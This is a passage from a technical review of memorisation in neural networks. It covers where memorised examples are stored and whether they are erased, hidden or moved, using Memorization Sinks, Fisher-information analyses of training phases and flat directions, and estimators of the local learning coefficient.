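When the other 99 articles were shuffled on every pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until that article returned. Both conditions used the same articles, so a general improvement on news text cannot explain the recovery. Larger models recovered more, with a sharp increase between 160 million and 410 million weights. The effect also appeared in image classifiers and in language models that started from random weights.

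A small mathematical model suggests why the order matters. It represents article $i$ by a point $Px_i$, where the matrix $P$ changes slowly, and uses fast weights $w$ that jump to the point for the current article. When training moves on to article $i+1$, $w$ is still at $Px_i$, so the update to $P$ pulls $Px_{i+1}$ towards $Px_i$. Repeated passes bring neighbouring articles closer together, and because each new pass returns from the last article to the first, the points form a ring. As $w$ travels round the ring, it moves away from the first article and then approaches it from the other side.

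The real networks show signs of the same structure. Pythia's last-layer weights trace a helix when plotted along their main directions of change, with one turn per pass through the articles. Training on an article also improves performance on the one before it almost as much as on the one after, so the benefit seems to come from similarity between neighbours rather than a learned prediction of what comes next.

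The other articles do not contain the first article's text, so the weights must have kept information specific to it even when its loss was highest. Compared with savings, this is stronger evidence that information can survive a rise in loss. But the mechanism depends on examples repeating in the same order, so it cannot explain how Duan and colleagues could recover texts from models trained on shuffled data.

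### Where memorised examples are kept

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the common view that image networks learn general patterns in their early layers and memorise odd examples in the last few. They trained networks on pictures, 10% of which had wrong labels. They then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels. Because the layer was retrained without these pictures, the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce the labels. A failure to recover the labels would be weaker evidence, since the retrained layer might have settled on a different solution.

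They then examined individual neurons (or channels, in convolutional layers). For a given picture, they repeatedly switched off the most important remaining neuron until the network's answer changed. On CIFAR-10, this took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered across layers.

This does not prove that five neurons store the whole memory, any more than the similar experiment by Eichin and colleagues did for Pythia. Other pictures of the same class push the network towards the true label, so a small disturbance may be enough to change its answer.

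Methods for locating memories also give different answers. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) tests these methods in two ways. The first test puts new information into a small, known set of weights and checks whether a method finds those weights. The second switches off the neurons a method has chosen and measures how much of a memorised sequence the model loses. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reviews this work and reports that removing the chosen neurons often damages other memorised sequences too.

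The number of neurons involved also varies with the type of memory. In image generators, *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced two thirds of the exactly reproduced pictures to five or fewer neurons each. When the generator had memorised only a picture's general template, about a third of the prompts involved 50 or more neurons.

### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, decide in advance where a language model should store repeated text. Their method changes the MLP layers as follows:

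1. In each layer, 70% of the neurons are shared and stay on for every sequence. The other 30% form a pool of "sink" neurons.
2. Each sequence has an ID that switches on a fixed 30% of the pool. A repeated sequence therefore uses the same sink neurons every time.
3. When the sequence appears, both its sink neurons and the shared neurons learn from it.
4. Every later sequence changes the shared neurons and wears away what they stored. A given sink neuron is on for only some of those sequences, so it loses less.
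5. When the sequence returns, the sink neurons already predict much of it. The loss is small, and the shared neurons receive only a small update.
6. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

A theorem describes the forgetting in step 4 for a simplified layer. After $m$ training steps on other sequences, the score that the layer gives to the memorised next token has fallen by at least

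$$\gamma\, m\, \epsilon\, c_{\min}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is the smallest overlap between the repeated sequence's neuron activations and those of any other sequence, and $c_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the probability that the layer gives any token. Each step on another sequence raises the score of that sequence's own next token and lowers the scores of all the others, including the memorised one. The more the activations overlap, the more this affects the repeated sequence.

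The proof assumes that the overlap is always positive and that no other sequence has the same next token. Its bound is also very weak. With 50,000 possible tokens, $c_{\min}$ is at most 0.00002. At a learning rate of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.5, a guaranteed loss of one point then takes at least a million steps. The theorem therefore explains the direction of forgetting but not its speed. A second theorem applies the same reasoning to sink neurons, where the loss shrinks in proportion to the share of other sequences that use them.

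Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 short stories, plus 100 that they repeated 128 times each. A normally trained model reached almost zero loss on the repeated stories. With the sink neurons switched off, the new model's loss on those stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. It predicted new stories about as well as the normal model and better than a model trained without the repeats. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text, switching off the sink neurons closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

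They also tried a stricter division, in which repeated sequences could update only the memorisation neurons and all other sequences could update only the general neurons. This made the model worse at predicting new text, and switching off the memorisation neurons made it worse still, because the general neurons had come to depend on them.

Removing memories from a normally trained model was harder. Integrated gradients, a method that scores each neuron's influence on the output, worked well for random strings but poorly for ordinary repeated stories. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model stores natural text partly with the same mechanisms it uses for language in general. Their own method avoids some of this overlap, but it needs reliable IDs for repeated text. It still worked when 10% of the IDs were wrong, but much less well when 50% were. The researchers have not tested it against deliberate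 attempts to extract the text.

### Telling the three cases apart

Information also moved in the Memorization Sinks experiment. Late in training, the loss on the repeated stories began to rise again when the sink neurons were off, so the shared neurons were losing text they had stored earlier. Someone testing only the shared neurons would conclude that the model had forgotten the stories. Memories can also move in models without sink neurons, as common phrases do between the layers of some small transformers.

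A combination of tests can separate all three cases, but no single test can. Each comparison in the table needs similar examples that the network never trained on.

| Test | Erased | Present but not reached | Moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the exact text | Same as for unseen text | Usually lower | Usually lower |
| Other prompts or small weight changes | No recovery | Some recover it | May recover it |
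| Training on the example again | No savings | Savings | Savings |
| Switching off the neurons that held it earlier | No specific effect | Removes the remaining advantage | Little effect, but switching off other neurons removes it |

The last row requires a reliable way to locate the memory at an earlier checkpoint, which current methods may not provide. Another approach uses Fisher information to look for directions in the weights instead of single neurons.

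Erasure is the hardest case to establish, because a better test might always reveal a trace, as Jagielski and colleagues found with an attack that used the exact batch order. For most purposes, showing that any remaining savings in relearning are too small to matter is enough. The *Hubble* model that ended training with no measurable memory of its first-quarter text would be a good one to test. If it relearned those passages no faster than the zero-copy controls, that would be good evidence that the information was gone.

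## Fisher information: phases of training and directions that hold memorised examples

Switching off single neurons can miss a memory that is spread thinly over many weights. Researchers can instead look at directions, which are combinations of weights that change together, and use Fisher information to measure how strongly each direction affects the network's output. Some researchers plot the total Fisher information during training to gauge how much information the weights hold. Others examine separate directions in a trained network to find the ones it uses for memorised examples.

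### Definition and an example

Move the weights $\theta$ by a small amount $\delta$ and compare the network's output probabilities before and after. A standard measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y|x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x)^\top\big]$$

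To compute the Fisher information matrix $F$, we take an input $x$ from the data, draw a label $y$ from the network's own predicted probabilities, and find the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights. We then multiply the gradient by its transpose and average over many draws, without using the dataset's labels. Moving the weights slightly along an eigenvector of $F$ changes the predictions a lot if its eigenvalue is large, and barely changes them if its eigenvalue is near zero. When a network predicts nearly all its training labels correctly, $F$ is also close to the curvature matrix of the loss.

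For a network with a million weights, $F$ has a trillion entries, so researchers often report only its trace, the sum of its diagonal. The trace equals the average squared length of the gradient.

The simplest case is logistic regression with one weight, where the probability of label 1 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$. The gradient of the log-probability is $(1-p)x$ for label 1 and $-px$ for label 0, so

$$F = p(1-p)^2x^2 + (1-p)p^2x^2 = p(1-p)\,x^2$$

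With $x = 2$ and $w = 0$, $p$ is 0.5 and $F$ is 1. If the correct label is 1 and training raises $w$ to 2.3, $p$ becomes 0.99 and $F$ falls to 0.04.

### Blurred pictures and critical periods

A child with a cataract may never gain normal sight in that eye if surgeons remove the cataract too late. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred the CIFAR-10 pictures by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They trained a convolutional network on the blurred pictures for a set number of epochs, then on the sharp ones for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never matched one trained only on sharp pictures, and its final error was up to three times as high.

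To find the most sensitive period, they applied the blur for 40 epochs at different points in the run. It did the most lasting damage when it began around epoch 30, while test accuracy was still rising quickly. Blur that began much later had little or no effect on the final accuracy.

Other changes to the data did less harm than blur. The network recovered almost completely from a period of upside-down pictures or permuted labels. Replacing the pictures with random noise did some lasting damage. Achille and colleagues explain that noise contains no information about photographs, while a network trained on blurred photographs wrongly learns that they have no fine detail. When the blur ended too late, the first layer never developed filters for fine detail.

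The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, and with a different optimiser. It persisted at a constant learning rate, so the usual decline in the learning rate can't be the cause. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* reports that the effect was larger in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in networks without nonlinear units and attributes them to depth and the structure of the data.

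### The trace rises, then falls

Achille and colleagues also plotted the Fisher trace during ordinary training on sharp pictures. It rose steeply at first, then fell once test accuracy began to level off, although accuracy kept improving slightly. They call the rise the memorisation phase and the fall the forgetting or reorganisation phase. In their interpretation, the network first stores a lot of information about its training data and then discards what it does not need. They give several reasons:

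- **Precision.** If $F$ is small for a weight, one can round or delete that weight with little effect, so it holds little usable information. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, make this formal by adding random noise to the weights and counting the bits needed to store them at the precision the task requires. Directions with low curvature tolerate more noise and need fewer bits.
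- **Blur.** Networks trained on blurred pictures had a higher trace, which stayed higher after the blur ended. Achille and colleagues suggest that these networks had to memorise labels case by case.
- **Layers.** In normal training, the middle layers had the largest share of the trace. With blur until epoch 100, the top layers had the largest share and kept it after the blur ended. If the blur ended earlier, part of the share moved back to the middle layers. Upside-down pictures did not affect the shares.
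- **Task size.** The 2019 paper reports a lower final trace for networks trained on fewer CIFAR-10 classes.

Sensitivity to blur also closely followed the trace, peaking at about the same epochs. However, the researchers fitted one curve to the other using a formula with three free parameters, and both curves have a single peak, so a good fit is not very surprising.

Falzari and Sabatelli (2025, *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*) report a similar two-phase curve in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The curve appeared when the agent learned to control a simulated four-legged robot, but not a simulated swimmer. They interpret it as a sign that the agent has overfitted to its earliest experience. They used the "empirical" Fisher matrix, which is computed from gradients for the observed data rather than for outputs sampled from the network's predictions.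 Those gradients tend to shrink as the fit improves, which could explain the curve's fall without any forgetting.

The phase names also fit poorly with what happens to single examples. In the experiments with partly wrong labels, networks mostly learned shared patterns while test accuracy was rising, and memorised the wrong labels afterwards. If Achille and colleagues' networks behaved the same way, much of their memorisation of individual pictures would have happened in the "forgetting" phase.

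### Growing confidence can produce the same curve

In the logistic example, $F$ fell about 25-fold as $p$ rose from 0.5 to 0.99. The model did not forget the example, since its loss fell from 0.69 to 0.01. The drop in $F$ can be larger with more classes. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives the corresponding factor, $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$, which is 0.9 when ten classes are equally probable. If the correct class has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, the factor is 0.02, which is 45 times smaller.

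A model with two weights can reproduce the rise as well. Let the score be $z = w_1w_2$ for a single example with label 1, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The trace is then $p(1-p)(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. If both weights start at 0.1, gradient descent raises them together:

| Each weight | Probability of the correct label | Loss | Trace | Trace without $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.688 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
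| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.576 | 0.123 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.808 | 0.213 | 0.446 | 2.88 |
| 2.0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.141 | 8.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 12.50 |

The trace goes through both phases, although the model has only one example to learn and gets steadily better at it. It rises because larger weights make the score more sensitive, and it falls entirely because of $p(1-p)$.

Larger networks show the same split. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the largest curvature eigenvalue of a network trained on CIFAR-10 fell near the end of training, while the largest eigenvalue of the same matrix without the probability factor rose throughout. Once a network classifies most examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its final layer, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. This result is for the largest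 eigenvalue, not the trace, but the factor affects both.

Differences in confidence can also reverse a comparison between finished models. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) trained logistic regression on MNIST with and without weight decay, which limits the size of the weights and so makes predictions less confident. The strongest weight decay raised validation accuracy from 93.48% to 94.08% and average curvature from 0.0132 to 0.0171. For this model, curvature is the same as Fisher information. If Fisher information measured how much a model had stored, these results would mean that weight decay made the model store more, which seems unlikely.

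The same objection applies to several of the reasons for the information interpretation. A network damaged by early blur is probably less confident afterwards, which would raise its trace without any extra memorisation. A task with fewer classes is easier, so the network may be more confident at the end of training. The changes between layers are harder to explain this way, because the probability factor affects all layers and should largely cancel when each layer's trace is divided by the total. These changes are good evidence that early blur affects which layers the network relies on, but they do not show that the network forgets training examples.

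Achille and colleagues caution in their 2019 paper that the amount of information depends on an arbitrary choice of code. In a toy problem, the Fisher-based figure was 4,000 to 5,000 nats, while the weights shared only about 4 nats of information with the dataset.

### Controls that could separate the explanations

The tests with other optimisers and learning rates concern the lasting damage from blur, so they do not show why the trace falls. Achille and colleagues saw the same trend in the matrix's log-determinant, but that includes the probability factor too. More informative controls would be:

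- **Remove the probability factor** and recompute the trace. If it still falls, confidence is not the only cause.
- **Train with squared error**, whose second derivative with respect to the output is constant. Growing confidence then cannot shrink the matrix.
- **Compare training examples with held-out ones.** A general rise in confidence should lower the trace for both, while memorisation should create a gap between them.
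- **Follow single examples in the same run.** If the network is forgetting them, their loss should rise or their recall should drop as the trace falls.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares loss curvature on training and validation data for image generators, measuring it with respect to the input instead of the weights. The two curvatures separate when the generator starts to memorise. However, the curvature at a single picture did not reflect how many copies of it were in the training data.

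An intervention gives better evidence that the Fisher trace has some connection with memorisation. In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) trained networks with a penalty on the trace. The penalty slowed the learning of wrongly labelled examples more than of correctly labelled ones, and could significantly improve generalisation. So limiting a network's sensitivity makes wrong labels harder to memorise. The result doesn't show that a network forgets memorised examples when its trace later falls without the penalty.

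### Memorised text in flat directions

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it can be the same whether the curvature lies along one direction shared by every example or is spread over a thousand directions that each affect only one example. The individual eigenvalues differ between these cases. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the loss on each has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. The loss on one memorised example also has a curvature of 100 along a second direction, where the others have none. Averaged over all examples, the curvature is still 1 along the shared direction but only 0.1 along the second. The loss on a memorised example can therefore be sharply curved along a direction in which the average loss is nearly flat.

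Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this idea to remove memorised text from the language model OLMo-2 7B. The full matrix would be far too large, so they approximated the part for each weight matrix as

$$F_W \approx \mathbb{E}[gg^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

where $a$ is the input to the weight matrix, $g$ is the gradient at its output, and $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Pairing the eigenvectors of the two smaller matrices gives a set of weight components, ranked by the product of their eigenvalues. In the MLP layers of three of the model's 32 blocks, they kept the highest-ranked components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

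The table shows how often the model could still recite texts it had memorised. For training passages, the model had to continue a 64-token prompt for 48 tokens, while for quotations it had to produce only the last eight tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text, so lower is better.

| 7B model | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
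|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Weights removed using a list of texts to forget | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature method worked on quotations that were not used to choose its settings, whereas the method trained on a list of texts to forget worked much less well on them. However, removing the smallest singular values, which uses no curvature information, did about as well in the larger model. The 1-billion-parameter model could still recite 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature method, compared with 39.6% after the singular-value method. The Fisher matrix therefore helps in the smaller model, but the main result for the larger model does not depend on it.

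A fall in exact recall can overstate how much of a text the edit removed, as in the experiments that zeroed some of Pythia's weights. The rise in perplexity means the edit also increased the loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 nats per token.

A test on images is more convincing because the edit corrected the network's answers, which general damage would not have done. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% random labels and edited two of its layers. After the edit, the model gave 3.5% of the mislabelled images their memorised label, down from 81.6%, and gave 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

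The flat directions hold more than memorised examples. The edited language model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logic tasks, but only 74% to 86% on questions that require remembered facts and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220. Among factual questions, scores fell most on rarer kinds of fact, such as the names of companies' chief executives. A low eigenvalue therefore seems to mean that few inputs depend on a direction, whether it holds a memorised passage or something more general. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memorised text, since further training may bring it back.

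### Random images, wrong labels and the choice of data

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller network, ResNet-20, for which they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. In one experiment, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained the network until it classified everything correctly. They then projected one layer's weights onto its top $k$ Fisher directions and left the other layers unchanged.

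In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 training and test images, but with those directions the network classified fewer than 30% of the random images correctly (guessing would give 10%). In the last layer, accuracy on all three groups rose together as the number of directions, $k$, increased, so no choice of $k$ separated them.

The result also depends on which examples the researchers use to compute the matrix. In a second experiment, they gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels. When they computed the matrix from correctly labelled pictures only, projecting a late convolutional layer reduced recall of the wrong labels more than general accuracy. The network also gave many of the mislabelled pictures their true labels. When they included the mislabelled pictures, the separation between recall and general accuracy became weaker,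 and for all layers together it disappeared.

Since dataset labels do not enter the formula for $F$, the difference must come from leaving out the mislabelled pictures. The network may be less confident on these pictures, which could be part of the reason. If it gives the memorised wrong labels a probability of 0.95 and the labels of correctly labelled pictures 0.99, then $p(1-p)$ is almost five times as large for each mislabelled picture. Other things being equal, the mislabelled 10% would then contribute about a third of the matrix. The method works best when one already knows which labels are wrong, which limits its use for finding unknown memorised examples.

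Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each group contributes to each direction in the first layer. Ordinary pictures contributed most to the top directions, and random images contributed most to the bottom ones. But mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures contributed in the same ratio across the directions, so the idea that memorised examples occupy the bottom directions describes the random images better than the mislabelled pictures.

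The network seems to store even the random images partly in directions they share with one another. When the researchers removed the top nine directions of a single random image's Fisher matrix, accuracy on the whole set of random images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%.

### Recovering a general solution

Bernstein and colleagues then tested a small transformer on in-context regression. Each prompt contained pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and the model had to infer the hidden vector $w$ from the earlier pairs to predict the last $y$. All training prompts used vectors from a fixed set. The model's predictions for new vectors first improved, then got worse as it memorised the training set, which is called transient in-context learning.

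Projecting the MLP layer in the second of three blocks onto its top Fisher directions improved predictions for new vectors, closing about half the gap to the best early-stopped model, but worsened predictions for the memorised ones. Doing the same to any other layer made predictions worse for both. The finished model had therefore kept part of its earlier general solution, but the memorised solution was interfering with it.

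A linear model explains how removing directions can help. Its inputs have $r$ informative features and $d$ random "barcode" features, and some training labels are flipped. With $n$ examples, the fitted model partly uses the barcodes to match the flipped labels. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new data by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n - r - d - 1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label noise. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $r = 10$, the gain is about 11% of that variance with 100 barcode features and 68% with 400.

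The formula assumes that the barcodes are distinguishable from the informative features. If barcode features have a variance of 1, an informative feature needs a variance above $1 + \sqrt{d/(n-r)}$ to be distinguishable, which is 1.32 with 100 barcodes. Projection partly removes weaker informative features along with the noise, which may be why Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged arithmetic and rare facts.

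These projection experiments used trained networks, so they don't show when memorised examples come to be stored in the flat directions or whether the network later loses them. Repeating the projection at successive checkpoints would test this directly. The Fisher matrix also can't distinguish every kind of flat direction. At $w = 0$, a loss of $w^4$ and a loss that does not depend on $w$ both have zero curvature, but the weight can change without affecting the loss only in the second case. The local learning coefficient, a finer measure of degeneracy, does distinguish these cases.

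## The learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The Fisher matrix approximates the loss around a trained network as a bowl, which is often inaccurate near the bottom. For example, if a network multiplies two weights together, doubling one and halving the other leaves their product unchanged, so the best weights form a curve instead of a single point. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, for models like this. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient. Researchers who study training use a version for one trained network, the local learning coefficient (LLC).

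### Counting low-loss weights

Start at weights $w^*$ where the loss has a local minimum, and collect all the nearby weights whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by how fast the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of this set shrinks as the tolerance $\epsilon$ approaches zero:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

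Here $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in all the cases below. Each time the tolerance halves, specifying weights that meet it takes about $\lambda$ more bits. A low LLC means many nearby weights do almost equally well.

| Loss near the minimum | Weights within the tolerance | Volume in proportion to | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
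| $w^4$ | $-\epsilon^{1/4}$ to $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| Does not depend on $w$ | All nearby weights | Constant | 0 |
| $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$ | A ball of radius $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | $\epsilon^{d/2}$ | $d/2$ |
| $(w_1 + w_2)^2$ | A strip along a line | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |

Suppose the tolerance drops from 0.01 to 0.0001. With a loss of $w^2$, the allowed range of $w$ shrinks from ±0.1 to ±0.01, a factor of $100^{1/2}$. With $w^4$, it shrinks only from ±0.32 to ±0.1, a factor of $100^{1/4}$.

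In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues. Its loss behaves like the sum of squares in the table, so its LLC is $d/2$, half the number of weights. Neural networks are not regular, and their LLC can be far below $d/2$.

Steepness does not affect the LLC. The losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$ both have an LLC of 1/2, although the second has 100 times the curvature. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged, which is not true of most measures based on curvature.

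It is tempting to assume that a memorised solution must have a higher LLC than a general rule, but Lau and colleagues construct a counterexample. Their model has a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$$

where $f_1$ returns its input unchanged and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the data follow the lookup table, the best weight is 0, where the squared error grows as $w^{16}$ and the LLC is 1/16. If the data follow $f_1$, the best weight is 1, where the error grows as $(1-w)^2$ and the LLC is 1/2. The example is contrived, as they admit. But it shows that the LLC measures how easily a particular model can represent a solution, which may differ from how simple the solution is in itself.

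### Fit against complexity

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them, with more on those that predict the data better, and the result is the posterior. With $n$ training samples, the posterior probability of the region around a solution $w^*$ is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$, where the free energy $F_n$ is approximately

$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

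Here $L_n$ is the average training loss. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly, and it follows roughly from the volume law. With $n$ samples, weights whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the minimum lose most of their probability. The remaining weights have a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and each has a probability proportional to $e^{-nL_n}$. Multiplying this volume by $e^{-nL_n}$ and taking the negative logarithm gives $F_n$.

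Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but an LLC that is 10 higher. The simple solution has more posterior probability as long as $10 \log n$ exceeds $0.001n$:

| Samples | Complex solution's gain from its lower loss | Simple solution's gain from its lower LLC | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Simple, by $e^{82}$ |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | Simple, by $e^{15}$ |
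| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | About even |
| 150,000 | 150 | 119 | Complex, by $e^{31}$ |

If the two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC has more posterior probability at any large $n$.

These results concern Bayesian posteriors, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the region with the most posterior probability. According to Wang and Murfet (2026) in *Patterning*, the idea that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours is a hypothesis, not a theorem. Some papers still rely on it, including *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), which applies this kind of competition to grokking.

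Wang and Murfet tested the hypothesis on small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the nesting rule also requires correct nesting. To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers tested it on strings left out of training that only the nesting rule classifies correctly. On these strings, 100 models trained on the original data scored an average of 31.0%. Wang and Murfet then added training strings that raised the estimated LLC of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution almost unchanged. All 100 models trained on the new data learned the counting rule, with an average score of 0.4%.

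A third dataset, meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, instead lowered the LLC of both solutions. It lowered the nesting solution's more, and the average score rose to 49.7%. Both shifts are in the direction the theory predicts. However, new training strings also change every gradient during training, so the experiment can't show that the LLC caused the shifts.

### The estimator step by step

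Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near a checkpoint and see how much the loss rises:

1. Start at the checkpoint $w^*$.
2. Take a small step that combines the gradient on a batch $B$, a pull back towards $w^*$, and random noise:
$$\Delta w = -\frac{s}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big] + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } s$$
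3. Repeat this thousands of times, and discard the early steps, during which the loss is still rising.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by $n\beta$:
$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big[\,\overline{L_n(w)} - L_n(w^*)\,\big]$$

Multiplying the average excess loss by $n\beta$ converts it into a volume exponent. If the pull is negligible, that average is $1/(2n\beta)$ for a loss of $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4, both of which are correct.

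In theory, $\beta$ should be $1/\log n$, so $n\beta$ is about 4,620 for 50,000 training pictures. If the loss is 0.02 at the checkpoint and averages 0.12 over the sampled weights, the estimated LLC is 462.

### Temperature, localisation and step size

The estimate depends on three settings: the inverse temperature $\beta$, the strength of the pull $\gamma$ (the localisation), and the step size $s$. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula that shows how temperature and localisation interact. If the loss is a bowl, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

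$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}$$

A direction therefore contributes nearly its full 1/2 only if its curvature is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$. In Lau and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ was 1, which puts this cutoff at about 0.0002. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) uses $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$ for Pythia 6.9B, which puts the cutoff at 30. A direction with a curvature of 1 then contributes only 0.016, so estimates made with different settings are not comparable.

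Chen and Murfet describe the temperature as controlling the resolution of the estimate. They prove that, under certain assumptions, removing the weakest patterns from the data hardly changes the estimates for a language model. Raising $\beta$ makes the estimate sensitive to weaker patterns. A passage that appears once in a huge dataset is about as weak as a pattern can be, so an estimate at low resolution would probably miss it.

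The proof requires the curvature to stay below $\gamma/(n\beta)$ at every point the sampler visits. Under this limit, no direction contributes more than 1/4 in the formula above, so the pull dominates the loss. Chen and Murfet found no published curvature figures for large transformers, but they cite a largest eigenvalue of 150 for a small image network, well above the limit of 30.

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most for accuracy. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't travel far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too strong, the sampler becomes insensitive to the loss. If it is too weak, the sampler can reach weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which gives a negative estimate. The LLC cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is a sign of error,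 and Lau and colleagues removed such runs by hand. *Estimating effective dimensionality of MNIST models* reports negative or very high values whenever the noise and the pull did not suit how far the model had converged.

Negative values are also likely when the checkpoint is not at a minimum, because the sampler can then continue training. This is a serious problem when plotting the LLC during training, because most checkpoints are not minima. Chen and Murfet suggest that estimates can still be meaningful if the checkpoint is at a minimum for the patterns the model has learned so far, though they say that their theorem does not fully settle this. When *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* presented rising estimates as a sign of generalisation, a reader objected that the rise might only reflect the falling training loss.

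Checking the estimator requires models whose LLC is known. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by successive weight matrices. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values in networks with up to 100 million weights. The theory is much less complete for ordinary networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an exact method for models with two weights. Researchers therefore mostly compare estimates made with the same settings rather than rely on the absolute numbers.

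### Training loss and population loss

The theoretical LLC is defined on the population loss, the average loss over everything the data source could produce, but the estimator uses the training loss. Furman and Lau explain that the training loss depends on which samples are in the dataset, and that the population loss averages out this dependence.

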